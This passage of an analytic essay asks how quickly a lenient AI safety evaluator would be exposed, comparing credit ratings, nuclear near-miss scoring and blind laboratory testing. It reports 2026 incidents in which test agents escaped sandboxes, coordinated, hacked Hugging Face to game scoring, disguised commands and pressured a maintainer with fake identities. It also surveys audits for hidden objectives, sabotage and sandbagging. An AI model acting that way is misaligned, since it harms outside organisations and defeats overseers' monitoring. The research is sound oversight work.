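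Even an evaluator with no conflict of interest can give distorted verdicts. *Market Power and Reputational Concerns in the Ratings Industry* (Mariano, 2012) considers raters that face no pressure from issuers and care only about appearing competent. A monopoly rater with doubtful private evidence may then go along with what everybody already believes. Similarly, if experts and the press all expect a new AI model to be safe, an evaluator may agree with them even when its own tests hint otherwise.

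Most AI evaluators are young organisations, which may give them a further problem. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, describe a model from their own earlier work in which a patient, established rater can be truthful and let people gradually learn how accurate it is, but a newcomer that must win trust quickly to survive may not be able to do the same.

### Staff and rivals who might speak up

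People inside an evaluator know about leniency long before a catastrophe reveals it. The raters' employees had doubts. In April 2007 an analyst wrote that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Another hoped they would all be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". But the public read these messages in a report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2008, when the mass downgrades were well under way.

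AI evaluators' staff might speak up sooner, since many chose the work because they worry about the risks. But they often work under confidentiality agreements, and some may hope for a job at one of the labs they assess. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, list competition for analysts among the factors that change how much a rater gains from its reputation.

A rival might expose a lenient evaluator to win its business, but the evidence from rating agencies is mixed on whether competition makes raters stricter. Jeon and Lovo cite a study by Becker and Milbourn in which Moody's and S&P gave higher and less informative ratings as Fitch became a serious competitor. They also cite a study in which S&P began rating insurers and applied stricter standards than A. M. Best, which had been the only rater in that market. Whether a rival gains from being strict probably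 depends on who is paying. A developer looking for an easy pass would not want to hire an evaluator that exposes lenient rivals, but a government or an insurer might.

### Would faster progress expose leniency sooner?

Bond markets took years to test the raters' grades, but frontier models change every few weeks and soon have large numbers of users. A constant 1% yearly chance of catastrophe is the wrong assumption if the models an evaluator clears become more dangerous each year. If the yearly chance starts at 1% and doubles every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe reaches 50% within six years, compared with 69 years if it stays at 1%.

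Fast AI progress would put a lenient evaluator out of business sooner only if it brought a catastrophe sooner. It can also make evaluators less honest before then, because an evaluator that doubts it will exist in ten years has less future income to protect. In the table of thresholds, lowering the value of next year's dollar from 90 to 80 cents more than doubles the chance of exposure needed to keep an evaluator honest.

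### The raters kept their business

What happened to the raters afterwards is the hardest evidence to reconcile with this argument. If inflated mortgage grades lasted two to four years, the chance of exposure was roughly 25% to 50% a year. Given the repeated game's other numbers, a 2.2% chance should have been enough to keep the raters honest.

The raters may have thought exposure much less likely, or gained much more than 20% from leniency. Alternatively, exposure may have cost them little. The threshold rises tenfold, to 22%, if exposure takes away only a tenth of an evaluator's future income, and to 44% if it takes away a twentieth. The figures for Moody's suggest that much of its business was never at risk.

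Jeon and Lovo discuss a theory by the legal scholar Frank Partnoy that would explain this. For decades, American regulations gave banks, insurers and money market funds reasons to hold bonds with good grades from approved raters. Issuers therefore needed the grades whether or not anybody believed them, and Partnoy said they were buying a "regulatory license". Jeon and Lovo think there is some truth both in this theory and in the idea that raters depend on their reputations. They note that the big raters stayed very powerful after losing them. A 2010 US law removed many references to ratings from federal rules, but private contracts and investment guidelines still used ratings.

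AI law could easily create licences of this kind. If developers must hire an auditor from a short approved list, even an auditor with a poor reputation will have customers. A government could prevent this by removing lenient auditors from the list, but it would first have to identify them.

Exposure has occasionally destroyed an assessor, as when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the fraud at its client Enron. The big credit raters rated Enron investment grade until days before it went bankrupt, yet they stayed in business. *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2017) points out that auditors confirm what has already happened, which leaves little room for disagreement, while raters judge future risks. American law also treated ratings as opinions and gave them some of the protection journalists have. An evaluator who certifies that a developer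 followed its own safety rules is in a position like Andersen's, because someone can show that the certificate was false, whereas one who says a catastrophe is unlikely can always call that an honest opinion.

The raters survived with little punishment even after the record of defaults revealed their leniency, which weakens the contrast between finance and AI. But their case supports the narrower claim that leniency stays hidden for longer when there is no such record.

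### How much longer?

If only a catastrophe could expose a lenient evaluator, one that assessed ten models, each with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year, would go unexposed for about 100 years on average, compared with two to four for the raters. Staff, journalists, rivals and regulators will surely shorten that, but nobody has measured how likely they are to expose an AI evaluator's leniency in a given year. If the chance is 25%, the leniency would last about four years, hardly longer than the mortgage ratings did. At 10% it would last about nine years, as the deception at PIP did, and at 2% about 33.

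A reasonable guess is that a lenient evaluator would last around ten years, though anything from three years to several decades is plausible. The past cases are probably a biased guide, since people know about PIP, the 737 MAX and the mortgage ratings only because something exposed them. Weak certifiers that no one has caught are missing from these cases and have presumably lasted longer.

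## Can incidents and near misses stand in for defaults?

Nuclear regulators have a similar problem, because serious damage to a reactor's core is very rare. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore scores near misses, events where some of the steps towards serious harm occurred but the harm did not. AI developers and evaluators reported several near misses in 2026. If someone could score these too, they might identify a lenient evaluator well before any catastrophe.

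### How the NRC scores a near miss

In 1978 a committee that had reviewed the first big study of reactor risk urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make more use of operating data. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method.

Power companies have to report certain failures and shutdowns. Specialists at the Idaho National Laboratory review the reports, lately 100 to 200 a year, and screen out about 85% of them. For the rest, NRC analysts use a computer model of the plant to estimate how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong.

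Suppose a nuclear plant loses the outside electricity it needs for cooling. One of its two diesel generators fails, but the other starts and the core stays cool. Analysts treat the first generator as failed but give the second its usual chance of failing, say 3%. If the second had failed too, there might have been a 10% chance that the crew would restore power too late to prevent core damage. The chance of core damage was therefore 0.03 × 0.10, or 0.3%.

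The NRC also scores faults that never led to an emergency. Its list for 2024 includes a 195-day fault at the FitzPatrick plant, where an emergency generator leaked oil because a gasket failed. If a fault like that raised the yearly chance of core damage from 2 in 100,000 to 8 in 100,000 (these figures are invented), the increase over 195 days would be about 3 in 100,000.

An event counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The threshold for a precursor is higher for some shutdowns. An event can count even if nobody was at fault. A generator out of service for planned maintenance also counts, and a separate NRC programme deals with mistakes by the plant's owner.

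### Adding up the near misses

The scores can be added together to estimate how many accidents to expect. Here is an invented year at 100 reactors:

| Event | Number | Chance of core damage, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power loss with one failed generator | 1 | 0.3% | 0.00300 |
| Shutdown with a failed cooling pump | 2 | 0.04% | 0.00080 |
| Long generator outage | 5 | 0.005% | 0.00025 |
| Minor fault | 10 | 0.0005% | 0.00005 |
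| All events | 18 | | 0.00410 |

Dividing the total of 0.0041 accidents by 100 reactor-years gives a risk of about 1 in 24,000 per reactor-year. If the plants' owners had put the risk at 1 in 100,000, the near misses suggest that it was four times as high. At that rate, the plants would have one accident every 244 years on average. One event makes up nearly three quarters of the total, so a single year is weak evidence, but after several such years the owners would find it hard to defend their estimate.

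Adding up near-miss scores can easily overstate the risk. Suppose core damage requires a power loss and the failure of both generators. A power loss alone counts as a near miss, because both generators might have failed. A long outage of one generator also counts, because the power and the other generator might also have failed. Both scores include the chance of the same accident, so the total can be two or three times the true risk.

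The best-known comparison with a predicted risk comes from Minarick and Kukielka. Their *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982) used incidents at American reactors from 1969 to 1979 to estimate between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. That is 34 to 90 times the rate of core melts predicted by the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which was about one in 20,000 reactor-years. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since a core can suffer severe damage without melting. The 1982 estimate also partly reflects an actual accident, because Three Mile Island fell within the period. The comparison gave good reason to doubt the prediction, but the industry disputed the new estimate as much too high.

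The check also isn't fully independent of the prediction. The rate of power failures comes from observation, but the chance that the crew would have been too slow comes from a model of the plant, and the people who predicted the risk probably used a similar model. However, the NRC does use the near misses to correct its models.

### A hundred times faster, if the odds are right

Suppose an evaluator puts each model's yearly risk of catastrophe at 0.01% when it is really 0.1%. With 20 models in use, catastrophes alone would take 107 years on average to give 20-to-1 evidence against the evaluator. Now suppose that every catastrophe starts as a recognisable kind of near miss, and that one in 100 of these near misses becomes a catastrophe. The 20 models would then produce two near misses a year at the true risk, compared with one every five years at the stated risk. Each near miss provides as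 much evidence as a catastrophe, and near misses are 100 times as common, so the average wait falls to about 13 months.

But this only works if one near miss in 100 does become a catastrophe. If the figure is one in 1,000, two near misses a year are what we should expect at a risk of 0.01%, and the evaluator reported the risk correctly.

### Three disclosures in the summer of 2026

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps) on a difficult cybersecurity test. Each was supposed to work alone and without open internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack the AI platform Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research carried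 out. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took passwords, some internal data and four private collections of code. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards.

METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, so that they could cheat. Many of them had tasks that turned out to be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

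Smaller near misses preceded the break-in at Hugging Face. An agent left a note for other agents on 12 May, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty advised that the test need not stop. The agents' activity crashed an internal service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. If OpenAI had been obliged to report near misses to an outsider, as a power company is, the outsider would have had about six weeks' notice.

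OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six test runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which a model broke into the systems of real organisations. Irregular, an outside evaluator, ran the test environments. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

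The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The earliest incident dates from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

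The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test on seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

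Unlike most incident reports, these include a measure of exposure. Anthropic's figures work out at one run in about 23,500, and AISI's at one in 12. AISI had deliberately given every agent access to the internet, while nearly all of Anthropic's runs may have given the model no reason or opportunity to attack anything real. Anthropic doesn't report how many of its runs had a live connection. The roughly 2,000-fold difference between the rates therefore doesn't show how much worse the models behaved at AISI.

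AISI counted misbehavior in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The nine runs are not nine independent failures, because agents in later runs found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The 700 agents at Hugging Face are likewise not 700 separate near misses.

### What the assessments had said

Before the incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, dated 9 June, called the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "very low". It also warned that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that Anthropic's study of the model's internal workings indicated it was aware of breaking the rules when it did so. The card judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for helping to create new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. It also covers Claude Fable 5, which is the same model with more safeguards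 for general use.

Among outside evaluators, METR had made the most relevant prediction. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it considered whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought small ones were plausible but that the agents couldn't yet make them very hard to stop, which it expected to change substantially within months.

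| System | Verdict before the incident | Did the incident fall within the claim? | How the verdict looks now |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model | None published | No claim to compare | Nothing to score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Agents inside four companies (METR) | Small rogue deployments plausible, robust ones not yet, growing risk | Partly, though it involved later models and OpenAI had launched the agents itself | Not wrong, and the warning about growth looks good |
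| Claude Opus 4.7 | Company-wide risk of misalignment "very low" in February; its own card is a gap | As a near miss, not a catastrophe | Weakened |
| Claude Mythos 5, catastrophe | "Very low" | As a near miss, not a catastrophe | Weakened, and Anthropic has since raised the rating |
| Claude Mythos 5, behaviour | Sometimes reckless or destructive | Yes | Right |
| Claude Mythos 5, new chemical or biological weapons | Below the threshold | No | Unaffected |
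| Claude Fable 5 in general use | "Very low" | No, because its safeguards were absent | Untested |
| Anthropic's research model | None published | No claim to compare | Nothing to score |

To fill the gaps, someone would have to compare the incidents with the system cards for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.7. Two other rows are empty for a more worrying reason. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was for internal use, and a developer that assesses models only at release would never publish a verdict on one like that.

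None of the verdicts is clearly wrong, partly because "very low" is so hard to contradict. The original summary of the June card mistakenly gave the risk as "low", and Anthropic took 16 days to correct it to "very low". On 24 July, the day Anthropic found its three incidents, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described Fable 5's alignment risk as very low. By 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk as "low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures. Near misses therefore changed a developer's published verdict within about five weeks, whereas in finance verdicts changed only after a wave of missed mortgage payments.

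Anthropic may still have been right to say "very low" on the evidence it had in June, since a verdict that changes when new evidence arrives isn't necessarily lenient. The verdict would look more lenient if the June evidence already pointed to "low", but only someone who had seen that evidence could tell whether it did.

The September card also reports a newer near miss, which Anthropic rated as low in severity. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its test environment to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach. The card gives the incident and the verdict together, so the incident can't be used to test the verdict.

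### Faults in the tests

Anthropic regards its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Anthropic and Irregular left an internet connection open, and neither noticed for about three months. AISI opened its connection on purpose, but admits it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and some of its instructions led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within the rules.

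These are therefore partly findings about evaluators. Irregular and AISI are both organizations whose job is to test models, and both failed to keep agents away from the public. That is evidence of how carefully they run tests, but not direct evidence of how lenient they are. An evaluator can run tests carelessly and still report every risk it finds, as AISI did within weeks.

A faulty test doesn't fully explain what the models did. The open connection let Opus 4.7 reach a real company, but it doesn't explain why the model carried on after recognising that the company was real. At AISI, agents sometimes went beyond the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The NRC's practice seems right here. It uses one programme to assess how close a plant came to core damage, regardless of blame, and another to assess who was to blame.

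### Which near misses must be reported?

Power companies must report a broken generator even if the failure had no consequences, but AI laws mainly require reports of incidents in which somebody is hurt. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident in the law involve actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a near miss in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

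The attack on Hugging Face might qualify. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, an agent had disguised the command it was running. But the disguises were small and aimed at the test's automatic scoring, so a lawyer could probably argue either that the attack qualifies or that it doesn't. Anthropic's three incidents probably don't qualify, since nobody was injured and the models weren't trying to deceive Anthropic. The public may not find out how the state classifies such cases, because the law keeps the reports confidential and provides only for anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

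New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and its code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also centres on harm that has happened, such as a death, serious damage to property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure.

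Voluntary collections cover more near misses. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for how far the agent overstepped and how much it deceived. In 25 cases, the agent did both to some degree. The scores can rank the cases by severity, but they aren't probabilities, so their sum can't be compared with an evaluator's verdict.

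Exposure is usually missing as well. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a single entry in its incident monitor, covers all three of Anthropic's incidents. The entry's AI-generated summary mentions three organisations but not the 141,006 runs. By contrast, NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* offers a public database of every precursor since the programme began, and anyone can look up how many reactors were running at the time.

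Developers could easily publish more. According to the September card, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls, or did similar things, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored. The card doesn't give a count, which would be fewer than 100 cases if Anthropic monitored a million completions and fewer than 100,000 if it monitored a billion.

### Do small failures predict large ones?

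Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed in 1931 that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would also prevent large ones. Critics reply that small and large accidents often have different causes. BP's American refineries were reporting fewer personal injuries before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. An inquiry led by the former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken the improving injury figures to mean that its refining processes were safe.

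The NRC largely avoids this mistake by counting only events that could lead to core damage. A worker's fall from a ladder at a nuclear plant isn't counted. The same rule would exclude most entries in AI incident databases. A chatbot inventing a legal citation is a failure, but no plausible series of further failures would lead from it to thousands of deaths.

The summer's incidents pass this test for one kind of catastrophe, in which agents escape human control. They include several of the steps such a catastrophe would probably need: agents got out of their enclosures, worked together without permission and, in AISI's case, deceived people. But they are almost no evidence of whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, so an evaluator who is right about loss of control could still be far too lenient about weapons.

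Even for loss of control, a model's motive may matter more than its ability. Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own; they were trying to complete their assigned tasks. If catastrophes come mainly from models with hidden aims, then cheating on a test is like the falls from ladders. But a model that will attack a stranger's computers to get a better score could do a lot of harm without one. Such incidents are at least fair evidence against any assessment that relied on models staying within their instructions.

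### Developers who look harder will look worse

Anthropic found its incidents because it reviewed 141,006 runs. A developer that never checked its records would have had nothing to disclose. Suppose one company reviews all its runs and finds six incidents, while another reviews 5% of its runs and finds one. The second company will look safer, but it probably had about 20 incidents. If an evaluator insists on thorough monitoring, the models it approves will therefore look more dangerous than those approved by an evaluator that doesn't.

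Companies also have a reason not to report incidents. METR wrote that, while investigating the attack on Hugging Face, it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The nuclear industry has less of this problem because reporting is compulsory and the criteria are the same for every plant. For AI, readers need to know at least how many runs someone reviewed and how many incidents they found.

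### Who decides how near the miss was?

To score the attack on Hugging Face as the NRC would, an analyst has to estimate how likely it was to become a catastrophe. Suppose this would have taken three more steps. The agents would have had to aim at something more harmful than a good score, avoid detection for long enough, and then find a way to kill many people. One analyst might put the chances at 1%, 10% and 0.1%, which multiply to one in a million. Another might say 20%, 50% and 5%, which multiply to 0.5%, or 5,000 times as much. An evaluator that put the yearly risk at 0.01% for each of 20 models would expect 0.002 catastrophes a year among them. The second analyst would count this one incident as equal to two and a half years of that expected risk, while the first would count it as 0.05% of one year's.

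Reactor analysts disagree too, but they have decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail. AI analysts have a different advantage because they can rerun a model. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of AI incidents to ask whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances. An investigator could restart the agent many times from the point where it joined the attack, offer it more harmful options, and count how often it took them. That would replace one of the three guesses with a measurement. METR's planned review of Anthropic's incidents is to include all the transcripts and some access to the models.

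In the original run, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that the real internet was a simulation, but a rerun would take place in an actual simulation. If the model detected this and behaved differently as a result, the count would be wrong. However many times the investigator reran the model, they would still have to judge later steps, such as whether the agents could have killed anyone.

Scoring near misses can therefore reintroduce leniency. If evaluators scored near misses among the models they had cleared themselves, a lenient evaluator would judge that none had come very close to disaster. In 1998 the NRC's commissioners moved the precursor programme to the agency's research office and said that such work should stay independent of licensing, so that the people who approve reactors don't also judge how close those reactors came to disaster. The investigation at OpenAI is the closest equivalent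 in AI so far, though OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact anything that wasn't already public.

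## Can evaluators be tested on systems whose faults are already known?

Near misses are hard to score because nobody knows how close they came to catastrophe. A tester can avoid this problem by planting a flaw in an AI system and giving the system to an evaluator without saying what the flaw is, or whether there is one. Once the evaluator has reported, the tester can count hits, misses and false alarms.

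Sensitivity is the share of faulty systems that the evaluator flags, and specificity is the share of clean systems that it clears. An evaluator that flagged everything would have perfect sensitivity and be useless, so a good test includes clean systems too. Suppose an evaluator with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity examines 1,000 models, of which 50 are faulty:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
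|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty models | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Clean models | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| All models | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 235 alarms, or 19%, are correct. The clearances are more informative, because just 0.7% of the cleared models are faulty, compared with 5% of all the models. But if the evaluator's sensitivity were 22%, it would clear 39 faulty models, and 4.9% of the models it cleared would be faulty, so a customer would learn almost nothing from its approval.

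Real tests are much smaller than this. If an evaluator finds seven of ten planted faults, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 35% to 93%. If its true sensitivity were 35%, it would have about a 1 in 40 chance of finding seven or more, and if it were 93%, it would have about the same chance of finding seven or fewer. Finding 70 out of 100 would narrow the interval to 60–79%.

### Teams and agents hunting for hidden aims

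*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Samuel Marks and colleagues in March 2025, describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers trained a language model to seek high scores from the automated system that graded it in training, even where that system rewarded bad answers, and to keep this aim secret. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others could also study its internal workings and its training data.

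One failure is weak evidence that access made the difference, since the teams may also have differed in skill. AI agents can provide more evidence because they can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved the Marks game 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents solved it 42% of the time. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to solving it. The agents' makers had used the same game while developing them, so these scores may be somewhat too high. Still, an honest outside evaluator may miss a serious fault if it can only chat with the model.

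Another of Anthropic's agents, which looks for any worrying behaviour, found seven of ten planted behaviours, the same result as in the example above. It did this by producing many suspicious transcripts that a human then had to read.

A human reader also proved necessary in Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs on its own models before release. Three versions of Claude had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and two were harmless. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar part in Anthropic's real audits, then judged all five models correctly within a two-hour limit. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. It had noticed incriminating transcripts from the other two, but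 these got lost among the rest.

Three out of three is still consistent with a sensitivity as low as 29%, and these saboteurs weren't trying to hide. Evaluators did much worse against models whose makers wanted to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations split into two teams. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they concealed their abilities in tests. The other team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It judged only one of the five correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, while coin flips would have averaged two and a half. Taylor and colleagues say their sample is too small to give detection rates.

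### Larger collections and many false alarms

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger sample of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and each trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses at the planted behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent had only an ordinary chat interface, and in 58% with the best extra tool. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so the best auditors of late 2026 would probably do better.

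These averages combine very different results for different faults. Using chat alone, the agent discovered a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but the habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. An evaluator's sensitivity therefore depends on the kind of fault, and a good score on detecting flattery is little evidence that it can detect sabotage. AuditBench also can't measure specificity, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent isn't penalised for wrong guesses.

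Studies that counted false alarms have found many. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a model's answers and had to describe the model's hidden quirk or say that it had none. When the model had no planted quirk, Sonnet said so only about half the time under two of the prompts tested, and rarely when the prompt forbade the model from denying that it had goals. Sonnet's most common mistake was to treat a vague, harmless-sounding goal as a hidden one.

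A stronger auditor may find nearly every planted fault and still raise many false alarms. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra audit 32 small models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They had planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as underestimating the danger to a particular group of patients. Astra audited each model three times and could see only its predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the evidence is closer to 23 successes in 24 tries, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate. A script Liu and Yang wrote, knowing what kinds of flaw to expect, found all 24.

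But Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. Most of those described real but small irregularities, and 15% of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. A lenient evaluator could use such a long list to hide the one serious fault among forty trivial ones, then truthfully say after a disaster that the report had mentioned it. The tester should therefore score both whether the evaluator reported each fault and how serious the evaluator said it was.

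### Are planted faults like natural ones?

A score on planted faults is useful only if finding them resembles finding natural ones, and there are good reasons to think planted faults are often easier to find. Researchers usually plant a fault by briefly training a finished model on nothing but the bad behaviour, which can leave obvious traces inside the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting three harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes, in small language models. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the quirk showed up about equally often. Tools for reading a model's internals did much better on some versions than on others, and often did worst when the quirk had entered through the model's ordinary training data, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise.

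AuditBench shows a similar gap. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned theirs from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing.

Planting a fault can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models with planted decision rules and found that the planting had lowered their score on a test of chat quality to 86% of the original model's. A common tool that reads likely words off a model's intermediate calculations tended to work better when a gentler training method had preserved more of the model's general ability. A tester who tries to fool evaluators, as one team did in the sandbagging game, may also produce faults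 that are better hidden than any likely to arise by accident.

Some planted faults barely show in a model's behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 of AuditBench's smaller models and found that only seven clearly showed their stated behaviour. An auditor who finds no fault in one of the other six may be right, but will be marked as having missed one. A model with no planted fault can also have natural ones, and an auditor who correctly reports those will be marked as raising a false alarm.

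One way to settle the question is to try the same method on planted and natural faults. Kane and colleagues train a small part of a model on examples of a bad behaviour, on the theory that a model with a hidden tendency towards it will learn it more easily. The method distinguished models with planted faults from models without them. It also worked on two natural faults that other researchers had already found. Google's Gemma model expresses distress in long conversations, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two natural faults, and Kane and colleagues knew which faults to look for.

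Finding 70% of planted faults therefore doesn't show that an evaluator would find 70% of natural ones. Comparing evaluators on the same set of models is safer, but even their ranking may depend on the set. Some AuditBench tools that helped the agent with one group of models hurt it with another. Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones, because an evaluator that misses crude planted faults will probably miss subtle natural ones too.

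### Laboratories that know they are being tested

The human auditors in all of these games knew they were playing a game. This kind of test, called an open test, measures competence. A lenient evaluator has no reason to hold back in it, because no client is hoping for good news. In a blind test, the evaluator looks for the same fault but thinks it is doing ordinary work, so the result also depends on how hard it normally tries and whether it is willing to report what it finds.

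Medical laboratories routinely take open tests, in which they know that someone will mark their answers. *Multicenter External Quality Assessment Program for PCR Detection of Mycobacterium ulcerans* describes one in which two reference centres sent coded specimens to national laboratories to see whether they could detect the bacterium that causes Buruli ulcer, a skin disease. The laboratories weren't told which specimens were positive. Knowing that they are being tested can change how people work. According to *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, there is anecdotal evidence that some laboratories stop their other work and recalibrate their instruments when a test sample comes in.

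A blind test from the 1980s suggests how much it can matter whether evaluators know they are being tested. For *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone sent urine samples to 13 American laboratories as if they came from patients at drug treatment clinics. Depending on the laboratory, between 19% and 100% of the results on samples containing amphetamines were wrong. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew were tests.

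Open tests also tend to be easy. In the United States, firearms examiners compare the marks on bullets to judge whether the same gun fired them, and their error rates on the main commercial test are usually 1% or less, according to Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*. The president of the company that sells the test has acknowledged being "under commercial pressure to make proficiency tests easier". In 2023 the company sent out a harder test, in which none of the four questioned bullets came from the suspect gun. Examiners wrongly matched the three difficult bullets to that gun in 19% of their answers. A company that sells tests to the people who have to pass them is in much the same position as a credit rating agency paid by the issuers it rates, and a market in tests for AI evaluators could well produce easy tests for the same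 reason.

### How Houston disguises its tests

The Houston Forensic Science Center began sending its own analysts fake cases in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the programme covers toxicology, drugs, firearms, fingerprints, biology and digital evidence. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) explains how it works for guns. Staff from a separate quality division fire weapons that the police are about to destroy, or borrow colleagues' guns, and package the bullets exactly as the police would. They mark the bullets with ultraviolet ink so that they, but not the examiner, can later tell which gun fired each one. About one case in 20 is fake.

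Over five and a half years, examiners handled 51 fake cases. They reached these conclusions about pairs of items whose true relationship the quality division knew:

| True relationship | "Same gun" | "Different guns" | "Inconclusive" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
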